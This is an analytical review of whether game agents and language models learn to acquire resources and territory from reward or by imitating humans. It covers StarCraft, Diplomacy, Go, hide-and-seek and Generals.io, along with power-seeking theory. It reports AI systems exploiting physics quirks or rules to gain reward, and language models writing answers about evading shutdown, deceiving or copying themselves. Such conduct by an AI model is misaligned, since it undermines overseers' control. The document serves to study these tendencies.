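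Without the extra training, the same model, choosing orders for one unit at a time, scored 9.9% against six DipNets and lost all its centres in 53.3% of games. With the extra training, it scored 29.4% and lost all its centres in 29.0%. When the model without the extra training had to write all its orders at once, it scored 0.2%. So general human text gave the model some ability to hold territory, but the habit of winning territory came with the training on Diplomacy. Even without that training, the model did not have to work out that centres matter, because the instructions from Xu and colleagues described its task as using its army and fleet "to control the supply centers".

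*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game, including messages, without extra training. Even small models could finish games, and larger ones generally played better, but passive play was an early obstacle. At first, Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions in three rounds. They first told the model to support its own attacks before anyone else's, then warned it that nearly every hold wastes a turn, and finally told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and had it list the centres it would capture. Holds fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. Playing France under the last set of instructions, Devstral-Small, a similar model, took nearly twice as many centres and won nine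 games out of ten instead of three.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anything trained on human data will absorb a human urge to conquer. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing about war and rivalry, yet it ordered its units to hold more than half the time until it was told to attack. The cause may not be a lack of ambition, since Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on too little Diplomacy strategy. Their software also orders a unit to hold whenever a model repeatedly fails to give a usable order, so some of the holds were errors. In their benchmark games, between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid.

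The models' promises to each other show a similar pattern. Duffy and colleagues used another language model to judge whether four of the models, playing France, kept their word. Depending on the model, they broke 10% to 30% of their promises to leave another player alone and 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, so many of these broken promises may have been failures to attack. Three copies of the judge, run at different settings, agreed only moderately with one another.

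Talking may hold some models back further. With messages, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about equally well as France. Without messages, o3 did clearly better than Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points on a scale that adds a player's centres to the years it survives and gives a bonus for an early win. Duffy and colleagues noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it had a large army, and they suggest that these friendly relations made it reluctant to take territory from allies. The comparison does not show whether o3 played better without messages or Kimi-K2 played worse. If Duffy and colleagues are right, o3 had learned to hold back against its partners, which DORA, trained only against itself, never did with the people it played.

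## Do other game agents trained without human games gather resources and territory?

DORA took supply centres without training on human games, but a Diplomacy player wins by holding them. A cleaner test needs an agent that trains without human games and earns no reward for the things it gathers, which is possible in StarCraft.

### StarCraft agents without replays

In the paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released software that connects learning programs to the game and tested it with agents that started from random parameters. The agents played Terran against the game's easiest built-in opponent on one map, in games limited to 30 minutes. One group received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

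The other group earned reward whenever its Blizzard score rose. The score is the sum of a player's resources, upgrades, and the units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Mining raises the score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because a base built with 400 minerals counts for as much as the minerals did.

No agent in either group learned to win a game. The best agent rewarded for winning learned to lift its Terran buildings off the ground and move them out of range. The opponent then struggled to destroy them all within 30 minutes, so the agent could get a tie, which is worth more than a loss.

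Most of the agents rewarded by score left their first workers gathering minerals and built no further units or structures. They did not expand even though their reward counted resources directly. A second base with its own workers would have earned them more over a whole match, but taking a worker off the minerals reduces income at once.

The results were similar on a smaller task in the same study, where the agent starts with a limited base and earns reward for all the minerals and gas it collects in a fixed time, so it does best by training more workers and expanding. Of the three network designs the team tried, only the best version of one learned to raise its income by training extra workers and sending them to mine. It averaged 3,978 points, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player and 7,566 for a Grandmaster.

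A year later, a team at Tencent got much further by simplifying the agent's choices. In *TStarBots*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) wrote 165 high-level actions by hand for the Zerg race and trained an agent called TStarBot1 to choose among them about every two seconds. If the agent chooses to build a hatchery, the main building of a Zerg base, hand-written rules pick a worker, find a site near minerals and give the orders. An untrained agent can therefore start a new base with one choice, as long as it has enough resources. The AlphaStar agent that trained without replays had no such help and hardly learned to play.

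TStarBot1 trained without replays against the game's built-in opponents at six levels of difficulty, and its only reward was the match result. After a day or two of training, its better version won 81% of games against the strongest opponent, which cheats, and at least 90% against each of the others. An agent that chose actions at random won 13% of games against the easiest opponent and none against the rest.

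Sun and colleagues observed that TStarBot1 "tends to build 3∼4 bases to boost the economy growth". They also described two styles of play it learned. In one, it attacked as early as possible with a few units, and in the other it developed its economy and attacked only once it had a strong army.

This is the closest StarCraft comes to a clear case of an agent expanding as a means to winning, but the evidence is one sentence of observation. Sun and colleagues give no base count for the random agent, which had the same hatchery action and may have used it often by chance. Human designers also made building a base a single, reliable action, which made it easy for the agent to expand but didn't give it a reason to.

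TStarBot1 won only two of eleven informal games against people ranked Platinum or Diamond, the middle ranks of the online ladder, and lost consistently once an opponent noticed its tendency to rush early.

### Go and chess

In Go, two players place stones on a board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. DeepMind trained two Go programs that can be compared, one of which started from human games. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe how both were trained in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*.

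AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from 160,000 games by strong amateurs. It then trained by reinforcement learning on wins and losses against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the version trained only to predict human moves in 80% of games. AlphaGo Zero began without human games. Before each move in its training games, it simulated many possible continuations. Its network learned to predict the moves this search preferred and the eventual winner.

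Yin and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, became superhuman, so a program can learn to take territory in Go without copying people. This adds little to DORA's result, because territory decides who wins Go. But the reward does not grow with the margin, so a program that is certain to win by one point gains nothing by taking ten more.

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with the earlier AlphaGo also cannot isolate the effect of the human games. AlphaGo Zero had a different network design, used its search during training and received fewer hand-made inputs, and any of these changes could explain its greater strength.

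Chess comes closer to meeting both conditions. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, with the game's result as its only reward. A chess player wins by checkmate, whatever pieces are left on the board, so capturing pieces is only a means to that end. A chess capture also removes the opponent's piece without giving it to the capturing player. Shogi is more like acquisition, since players keep the pieces they capture and can return them to the board as their own. It is hard to imagine a strong shogi player never doing this, but that is an inference from the rules and AlphaZero's strength, not a measurement of its play.

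### Boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, measured what their agents took in a hide-and-seek game that did not reward them for taking it. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders earn 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers earn the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

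The first 40% of each game is a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and no agent receives reward. Agents can drag nearby objects or lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, which gives that team exclusive control of it.

The agents trained from scratch by self-play, and their strategies changed in six stages:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
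2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and hid inside.
3. After another 75 million, seekers dragged ramps to these shelters and climbed in.
4. Ten million games later, hiders began using the preparation phase to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow.
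6. Hiders responded by locking every box they could before building their shelter.

At the second stage, hiders took boxes because they could use them. At the fourth stage they took ramps they had no use for, and by the sixth they were also locking boxes they did not need for a shelter. In both cases they gained by keeping the objects from the seekers.

Baker and colleagues tracked how many objects agents moved and locked during training, and these counts changed as new strategies appeared. The six stages of strategy appeared in the average of three training runs. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

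The hiders could not have learned to lock boxes and ramps from human games, and the reward had no term for either object. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence that agents can learn to take control of things purely as a means to another goal. It is weaker evidence about growth, because a locked box does not produce more boxes, whereas a StarCraft player can use income from one base to build the next.

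The result also depended on the environment's design. When the team removed the walls and put one agent on each side, training produced only two stages. In some of these simpler versions, the hiders ran away holding boxes as shields.

Variants of the game that included food show more clearly when agents gather. In one, hiders could eat food for extra reward, but only while all of them were hidden. They learned to build their shelter around the food. In another, the food disappeared when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was small, hiders built a shelter large enough to enclose every place the food might appear. When the square's sides grew to a quarter of the length of the play area's sides, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. The team does not say why. A larger shelter may have taken too much effort, or may have been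 too hard to discover.

In a third variant, seekers earned reward for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort over the food. They protected the food by controlling their opponents' movement, without holding the food. If "power" means the ability to decide what happens, as it does in some of the theoretical work, this is a clearer example of it than an extra base in StarCraft.

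The hide-and-seek team also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. These agents moved boxes a lot when the novelty reward counted only box positions, and much less when it counted everything an agent could observe. Competition led the agents that played hide-and-seek to take hold of objects without the designers hinting at what was worth moving.

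### Paying for land, and not paying for it

Straka, Lisý and Schmid note in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, learned without human demonstrations but with dense rewards that its designers wrote by hand. OpenAI Five is therefore a poor test of whether an agent gathers resources unprompted.

Generals.io, a browser game, can be used to compare agents trained with and without rewards for gathering resources or territory. Two players each start with one base, called a general, on a grid partly hidden from view. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Armies take the cells they move into, and those cells help produce more troops.

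In Generals.io, a general yields one unit every two turns, or 25 units in 50 turns. An ordinary cell yields one unit every 50 turns, so a player with a general and 25 ordinary cells has twice the income of a player with only a general. Castles, which stand at fixed places on the map, produce as much as a general, but capturing one takes 40 to 50 units, and it needs 80 to 100 turns to produce that many. Land and castles do not count towards victory, so they are a means to winning, as bases are in StarCraft.

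Two teams with some members in common each built an agent, and the earlier agent started from human play. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate play from 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player, and then improved it by self-play. When they rewarded it only for winning, it soon learned to spend most of its time gathering an army and attacking, a strategy that experienced players could fend off.

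Straka and Schmid then added a reward for being ahead in land, army and castles. The agent became more cautious and built up a material advantage, and it won 71.9% of games against the version rewarded only for winning. So although the agent's training began with strong human games, the reward for winning had moved it away from steadier play, which the reward for land restored. Early AlphaStar agents also favoured quick attacks.

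The extra reward needs some explanation, because it pays for land without making land a goal. Let Φ(s) measure how far ahead the agent is in position s. In a simpler version that Straka and colleagues tested, with a and a′ for the two players' armies and l and l′ for their land,

Φ(s) = 0.3 · ln(a/a′) / ln 1.6 + 0.3 · ln(l/l′) / ln 1.3

with each of the two fractions capped at −1 and 1. An agent with 10% more land than its opponent gets about 0.11 from the second term, and one with 30% more gets the full 0.3. On each turn, the agent earns the change in Φ. Adding up these changes over a game of T turns, all the terms in the middle cancel:

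Σ [ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Φ is zero at the end of the game, so the total shaping reward depends only on the starting position. An agent that captures land earns reward immediately but loses it by the end, so its best strategy is the same as if it were rewarded only for winning. The shaping reward changes how quickly an agent learns that land is useful.

The 2026 agent had neither human games nor these extra rewards. Straka and colleagues trained it from random parameters, entirely against itself, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained agent rarely captures a distant general by accident, so the team first placed the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart and then moved them further apart in stages. AlphaStar's designers had solved the same problem with replays.

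The resulting agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months on the public ladder, winning 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat one of the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and the other 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other because of a connection failure.

Straka and colleagues report ratings and wins, but not how much land the agent held. It probably held a lot, since an agent that kept only its general would earn 25 units while an opponent with 50 cells earned 75, and its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. But an army takes the cells it crosses on the way to the other general, so the total matters less than whether the agent took more land than it needed to reach its opponent.

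The designers did direct the network's attention to land by including in its inputs both players' land totals and a record of the opponent's totals over the last 512 turns. Human players can see these totals too, and the inputs don't themselves reward the agent for holding land, but an agent that had to count cells itself might have learned the value of land more slowly.

In a separate experiment, Straka and colleagues trained four matched pairs of smaller agents, with and without rewards for land and army. The agents with these rewards led by an average of about 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and about 90 after 48 hours. By then, two of the pairs were level, while the agent with the rewards kept a large lead in the other two. The team suggests that the gap would narrow further with longer training. If so, the 2025 agent might have dropped its early rush if it had trained for longer.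 It trained for 36 hours on one graphics processor, while the final 2026 agent trained for seven days on four.

### The agents compared

The table shows only whether each agent trained on human games and what earned it reward. AlphaGo Zero and DORA earned reward only for results, but territory decides the result in the games they play.

| Agent | Game | Human games | What earned reward | What the agent did |
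|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 agents, rewarded by result | StarCraft II | none | winning | never won; the best moved its buildings out of reach |
| 2017 agents, rewarded by score | StarCraft II | none | resources, units, buildings | mostly kept the first workers mining |
| TStarBot1 | StarCraft II | none | winning | tended to build three or four bases, and also rushed |
| AlphaGo | Go | imitation first | winning, by territory | reached professional level |
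| AlphaGo Zero | Go | none | winning, by territory | became superhuman |
| AlphaZero | chess | none | winning | mastered the game |
| DORA | two-player Diplomacy | none | winning, by supply centres | took a majority of the map against strong players |
| Hide-and-seek agents | hide-and-seek | none | staying hidden, or seeing hiders | locked up boxes and ramps |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | none | winning and hand-designed extras | beat the world champions |
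| 2025 agent | Generals.io | imitation first | winning, land, army, castles | built up a material lead |
| 2026 agent | Generals.io | none | winning | became superhuman; land not counted |

Five rows meet both conditions, but the 2017 StarCraft agents were too weak to show anything about expansion, and chess, which AlphaZero played, has captures but no income. The other three are TStarBot1, the hide-and-seek agents and the 2026 Generals.io agent. Hide-and-seek provides the best evidence of behaviour, because Baker and colleagues counted the objects that agents locked. TStarBot1 is the only one of the three that someone saw building an economy, but it was a mediocre player with hand-written actions. The Generals.io agent is by far the strongest player in a game where land produces income, but nobody has published its land totals.

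Those totals would be easy to obtain because Straka and colleagues released the replay file of every rated game from the two months, and their simulator can reconstruct the board on each turn. Someone could compare the agent's land with its human opponent's just before each 50-turn bonus, counting cells on the route to the enemy general separately. If the agent regularly held more land away from that route than the people it beat, neither copying nor a reward for land could explain the difference.

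## If the behaviour was copied, does the objection from human evolution hold?

TStarBot1 built extra bases and the hide-and-seek agents locked up boxes without any human games to copy, so a program can learn acquisitive behaviour from reward. AlphaStar and CICERO may still have copied theirs. Pinker, LeCun and Zador trace the wish to dominate to natural selection, and someone who shares their view could explain away both agents like this:

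1. AlphaStar and CICERO learned much of their play from records of human games.
2. The people in those records expand because evolution gave them drives to acquire things and beat rivals.
3. A network that learns to predict human moves takes over the drives behind them.
4. The two agents' acquisitiveness is therefore borrowed from human evolution.
5. Their games are therefore no evidence that a machine without an evolved history would acquire things.

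Nobody disputes that the agents learned from human games. The rest of the argument depends on why people expand, what a network learns by copying them, and how reward affected the copied behaviour.

### People expand because it wins games

A StarCraft player doesn't need an evolved drive to have a reason to expand, since a second base eventually brings in more resources than it took to build, and the player can spend them on a larger army. The replays that AlphaStar copied also came from the top 22% of players. Someone who often expanded greedily when an attack was coming would lose those games, and enough losses would push them out of that group. The 16,000 games used for fine-tuning came only from highly rated winners. Both sets should therefore contain more well-timed expansions than average players' games do.

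If people expand when the enemy is far away and defend when an army is close, a system that imitates them learns to do the same. This is a strategy, and the system can learn it without any tendency to gather things for their own sake.

An evolved drive to expand would lead players to expand even when doing so lowered their chance of winning. Suppose that in some kind of position players would win most often by expanding half the time, but they expand 60% of the time. A model that imitated them would also expand 60% of the time. The extra ten points might come from greed, a popular tutorial or a shared misjudgment, and the replays would look the same in each case. So imitation can transmit a human bias, but the bias need not come from evolution. In AlphaStar, it would also be a bias about StarCraft positions, since StarCraft commands are the only actions AlphaStar can take.

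### Would reward have removed a habit that did not pay?

Wherever AlphaStar's tendency to expand came from, the agent then trained for 44 days on match results. If expanding had made it lose more games, reinforcement learning should have made expansion rarer. This is a good reply to the objection only if training could freely change the agent's behaviour, and training penalised AlphaStar throughout for departing from human play.

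The rule in CICERO's planner gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Take a single choice between expanding and attacking. People expand with probability h, expanding changes the expected result by Δ, and the penalty has weight w. If the agent's own policy comes first in the KL divergence, its best probability of expanding, p, satisfies

p / (1 − p) = h / (1 − h) · exp(Δ / w)

Suppose human players expand 60% of the time, and expanding lowers the agent's average result by 0.02 on AlphaStar's scale from −1 to +1, which is one win fewer in a hundred games. If the weight on matching human play is 0.1, the agent still expands 55% of the time. If the weight is 0.01, it expands 17% of the time. If expanding instead lost the agent 25 wins in a hundred, it would expand only about 1% of the time, even at the larger weight. So if AlphaStar kept expanding, expansion was probably not very harmful,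 but this does not show that it helped.

The inference is stronger for CICERO, because a tiny gain in expected score was enough to override a human preference, at least among the 35 plans it considered.

The same penalty also holds back an agent that would gain by expanding more often than people do. If expanding adds 0.05 to the expected result, an agent without the penalty should always expand, but an agent with a penalty weight of 0.1 does so only 71% of the time. Copying people can therefore make an agent less acquisitive than reward alone would.

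Some evidence suggests that copying humans can restrain an agent. Vinyals and colleagues think AlphaStar neglected some of the abilities its interface gave it because of the human prior. In Diplomacy, the agent that stayed closer to human play let weak neighbours survive, while DORA picked needless fights. The abilities AlphaStar neglected had nothing to do with gathering resources, so applying the same explanation to its bases is a guess. But if the guess is right, agents trained without human games would acquire more than AlphaStar did once they were strong enough to profit from it.

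### When the rules pay for territory

Diplomacy's rules score supply centres, so an agent that collects them is no evidence of a general drive to acquire things, whether it learned from people or from reward. A general drive would carry over to tasks where acquisition earned nothing. To look for one, a researcher would have to put a trained agent in a game where centres didn't count and see whether it kept taking them.

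The evolutionary objection is stronger when it is about the games' rules rather than copied moves. People invented StarCraft and Diplomacy, and other people chose them as tests for AI. If evolution gave humans a taste for conquest, that taste may explain why so many of our games reward it. Removing every replay from training would not remove this influence. DORA trained without human games, but it still trained under rules that people wrote, in which conquest wins.

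The objection in this form doesn't refute the instrumental explanation, since DORA still had to learn that an early capture helps a later one. But it limits how far the result generalizes, because games that people enjoy are a biased sample of the tasks a machine might face. Acquisition probably helps more often in those games than in other tasks.

### An argument that needs no human data

Turner and colleagues set out to clarify a disagreement between researchers who expect trained agents to seek resources and others who reply that such agents need not have human-like instincts. Their theorems involve neither human players nor instincts. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states, each worth some reward, and its next state depends only on its present state and its action. The power of a state s is

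Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V* is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the discount on later reward, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) means that an agent gets no credit for where it already is, and the factor in front turns a long-run total into an average per step. By this formula, the choice between two random places described earlier has a power of 2/3, against 1/2 for a single place.

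A small example shows why most reward functions favour the larger choice. One door leads to outcome X, and another leads to a room where the agent can pick Y or Z. The outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which allows six arrangements. X is best in two of them, so the first door is the better choice in two arrangements and the second door in four. The proof is to swap the values of X and Y in any arrangement where X is best, which makes the second door better. Every arrangement that favours the first door therefore has a partner that favours the second. The reverse is not true, because when Z is best, the second door is still better after the swap.

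The theorems assume that an agent acts optimally and that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. StarCraft doesn't obviously meet the second condition. A player who spends 400 minerals on a base can't also spend them on eight soldiers, so the futures open to a player who expands don't simply include those open to a player who attacks. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* raises a more general worry that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the tendency to seek power predicts little. According to the paper, predictions are likely to be better where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

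In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but offer resource accumulation only as a conjecture. He also doubts that counting reward functions can predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the model's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same. Thorstad replies that this gives up the method of counting states, which was the original reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

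He adds that an agent maximizes its own values, regardless of what most rearrangements of those values would favour. AlphaStar's reward is known, so we can ask whether bases help it win StarCraft without averaging over possible goals. The theorems have a narrower use in answering the evolutionary objection. They describe an agent with no ancestors that has a reason to keep its options open, so natural selection is not the only possible source of such a reason.

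Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimal play in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its reward, redirects what it does. Using the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example, they argue that agents trained by more advanced reinforcement learning are more retargetable and so more often make the same useful choices, such as leaving the first room.

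An agent that only imitates people is hardly retargetable in this sense, because changing what counts as winning would not redirect it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect AlphaStar's supervised agent to seek power, and any expansion by that agent needs another explanation, such as copying. Reinforcement learning made AlphaStar more responsive to reward, though the penalty for departing from human play reduced that responsiveness.

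### Game agents in the debate over power-seeking

The longer published arguments that AI systems will seek power rely mostly on theory or on agents other than AlphaStar and CICERO, so a successful objection to these two examples would not weaken the claim much. The commenter who offered AlphaStar as an example of instrumental convergence did so in a forum thread.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside cite the hide-and-seek agents in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) as proof that systems trained by reinforcement learning have "already developed instrumental goals". The copying objection doesn't apply to these agents, since they trained from scratch. But "goals" is a stronger word than the evidence supports, because the experimenters counted how many boxes were moved and locked and did not measure what the agents were aiming at.

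*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites neither AlphaStar nor CICERO. Hadshar found the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical case weak, with some demonstrations in toy environments and no convincing real-world example. She interviewed six researchers, all of whom work on existential risk and none of whom doubt it. One guessed that conceptual arguments carry perhaps 60% of the weight and empirical examples 40%.

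Hadshar's definition of power-seeking may explain why game agents like AlphaStar are missing. She takes it from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defines power-seeking as efforts to gain power "in ways that designers didn't intend" because of a problem with the system's objectives. Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists the AlphaStar paper in its references, but AlphaStar's expansion to new bases would not meet his definition, because DeepMind wanted the agent to win and strong players win by expanding. The hide-and-seek agents that rode boxes to the shelters come closer to meeting it, since they exploited a quirk of the simulated physics.

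Thorstad distinguishes two claims that writers often merge, and the distinction also bears on game agents. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The second is that many agents will pursue them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

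A game agent trained only to win has no comparable goal to weigh against winning, so if taking a base helps it win, it will almost automatically learn to take one. Such agents show clearly that reward can produce acquisition, but they are a poor guide to systems with several goals. AlphaStar is a partial exception, since its penalty for departing from human play acted as another goal that sometimes competed with winning.

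### Where a behaviour came from and whether it lasts

If the objection is right and AlphaStar copied all its expansion from people, its games would be no evidence that reward produces acquisition. But AlphaStar would still have the habit of expanding, and a developer who trains the next system on human records may give it the same habit. The fact that machines never underwent natural selection would then be little comfort, because they would have acquired some of its results through imitation.

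A copied habit can fade, survive or grow during later training, so knowing that it was copied is not enough to predict which will happen. DNVI, the Diplomacy agent that began by imitating people, matched human orders less and less often as self-play went on. SCC, the Terran agent, ended up acting much faster than it had learned to during imitation.

Language models raise the same problem, because they too begin by imitating people, learning to predict human text. Hadshar applied the copying objection to them, writing that they might express a desire for power "merely because their training data contains similar text". *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compared stages of training in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, by giving 16 saved versions of it the same 76 tasks. The tasks came from InstrumentalEval, a test that He and colleagues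 introduced in a 2025 paper on whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed behaviour such as evading shutdown, deceiving people or copying itself.

| Stage of training | What the stage rewards | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | matching example answers | 25.0% |
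| Preference training | the answers that a preference set favours | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, final | the same | 11.8% |

In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning, when the model had been trained mainly to imitate, to 22.4% at the end of training. The smaller model's rate, however, had nearly doubled during training. Alparslan and colleagues observe that a reward for a correct proof or program gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or preserve itself. The late decline fits that observation, and it fits the idea that reward weakens a copied tendency that doesn't help earn reward. In StarCraft, where expanding does help, reward should strengthen the tendency.

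The evidence is thin, however. Each task counts for 1.3 percentage points, and a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, against 88% at the end. None of the six behaviours tested is gathering resources as such, and the test measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. The wording of a prompt can matter more than the training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions had a rate 79 percentage points higher when a short addition to the prompt encouraged such behaviour than when one discouraged it. The difference was 35 points in the untuned version, which had only learned to predict text.

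### An experiment that would separate the causes

StarCraft is better than a language model for testing where acquisitive behaviour comes from, because bases are easy to count. A researcher could remove most of the expansion from the human records, train an agent on what remains, and see whether rewarding it for winning brings expansion back.

The replays are public, so the researcher would count how many bases each player had built by, say, the eighth minute, and make one set in which only 5% of players had expanded and another with the ordinary mix, assumed here to be 60%. Both sets should contain only games that lasted beyond the eighth minute, since shorter games leave less time to expand, and the two should match in player rating, map and races. The first set needs some expansions because, without them, the agent might fail to expand only because it never discovered how to build a base.

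Each imitator would then train by reinforcement learning on match results alone, without the pseudo-rewards for following the statistic z. The opponents should stay fixed, so that a change in the agent's expansion can't be a response to changes in theirs. Vinyals and colleagues did this in some tests by training agents against a frozen mixture of ten early exploiters. Counting would be easy because AlphaStar's input already lists its workers and the number assigned to each base.

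The main variable is the weight on the penalty for leaving the imitator's play. The rule given earlier predicts what should happen if expanding is worth 0.2, or ten extra wins in a hundred games:

| Penalty weight | Agent trained on few expansions | Agent trained on ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 99% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

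If expansion helps an agent win, the two agents' expansion rates should differ greatly under a strong penalty and converge as the penalty weakens. If expansion makes no difference to winning, the rates should stay at 5% and 60% at every weight in the table. If it makes winning less likely, both rates should fall as the penalty weakens, which would be the best evidence that the bases in ordinary records were a human habit. These figures treat expansion as a single choice, whereas a real agent makes thousands, so only the pattern matters.

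The agent trained on few expansions might still stay near 5% with no penalty, either because expansion isn't worthwhile against these opponents or because the agent never learned to use a second base well. To find out which, the researcher could spend a few hours rewarding it for expanding and then withdraw the reward. If the agent kept expanding, it had only needed practice, but if it stopped, expansion probably wasn't worthwhile. The researcher could also use a map where the starting minerals never run out. An agent that expands for the income should expand less there, while one that expands out of copied habit should change less.

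Testing two sets of replays at five penalty weights, with three repeats of each combination, would take 30 runs. If each run lasted 10 billion steps, as in AlphaStar's original ablations, together they would take about 13% of the computing time of its full league. The same experiment in Generals.io would need much less computing, and would measure land held away from the enemy general instead of bases. Thirty runs as long as the 2025 agent's would take 45 days on one graphics processor.
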